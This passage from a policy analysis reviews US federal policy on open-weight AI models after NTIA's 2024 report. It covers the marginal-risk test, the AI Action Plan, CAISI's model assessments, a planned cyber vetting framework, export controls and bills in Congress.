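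Under NTIA's marginal-risk test, a new American open model about as capable as GLM-5.3 would add little risk, because nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3, and restricting the new model would bring little protection. Each powerful release therefore weakens the case for restricting the next one, even as total risk rises. NTIA warned against excusing unsafe models on the grounds that equally unsafe ones exist, but its test provides no way to act on that warning once a foreign developer has published such a model.

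### Federal policy since the report

In January 2025, less than six months after NTIA's report, the government revoked the executive order that had prompted it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more favourable to open models. It encouraged developers to release them but left the choice to each developer, and it proposed better access to computing for startups and academics. This was close to the policy of promoting openness, which NTIA had been unwilling to adopt without a monitoring programme.

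Some monitoring continued. NTIA had expected the US AI Safety Institute to test leading models, and its successor, CAISI, also tests open ones. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September and worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers another open-weight model. Both assessments are the kind of evidence NTIA wanted. The harder part of its plan was deciding in advance which results would trigger which responses.

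The Trump administration's main attempt at such a rule is a voluntary framework for examining the cyber risks of advanced models, which the White House drew up following an executive order of June 2026. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it would exempt open-weight models. Citing US media, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026) added that the government might still review an open model later if its abilities jumped. For open weights, a review after release would come too late. The details remain uncertain because the framework was still unpublished in October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

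Federal controls have so far restricted closed models more than open ones. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its hosted models (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. The same month, the administration held off adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, although an interagency panel had approved the step. The administration wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

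Support for American open models has also been uneven. A White House list of 15 critical technologies omits open-weight AI, as Stan noted in August (*The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, 2026). A bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress in September (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee's recommendations in November included building an American alternative and finding out which models US organisations run. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still asking lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across industries (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).
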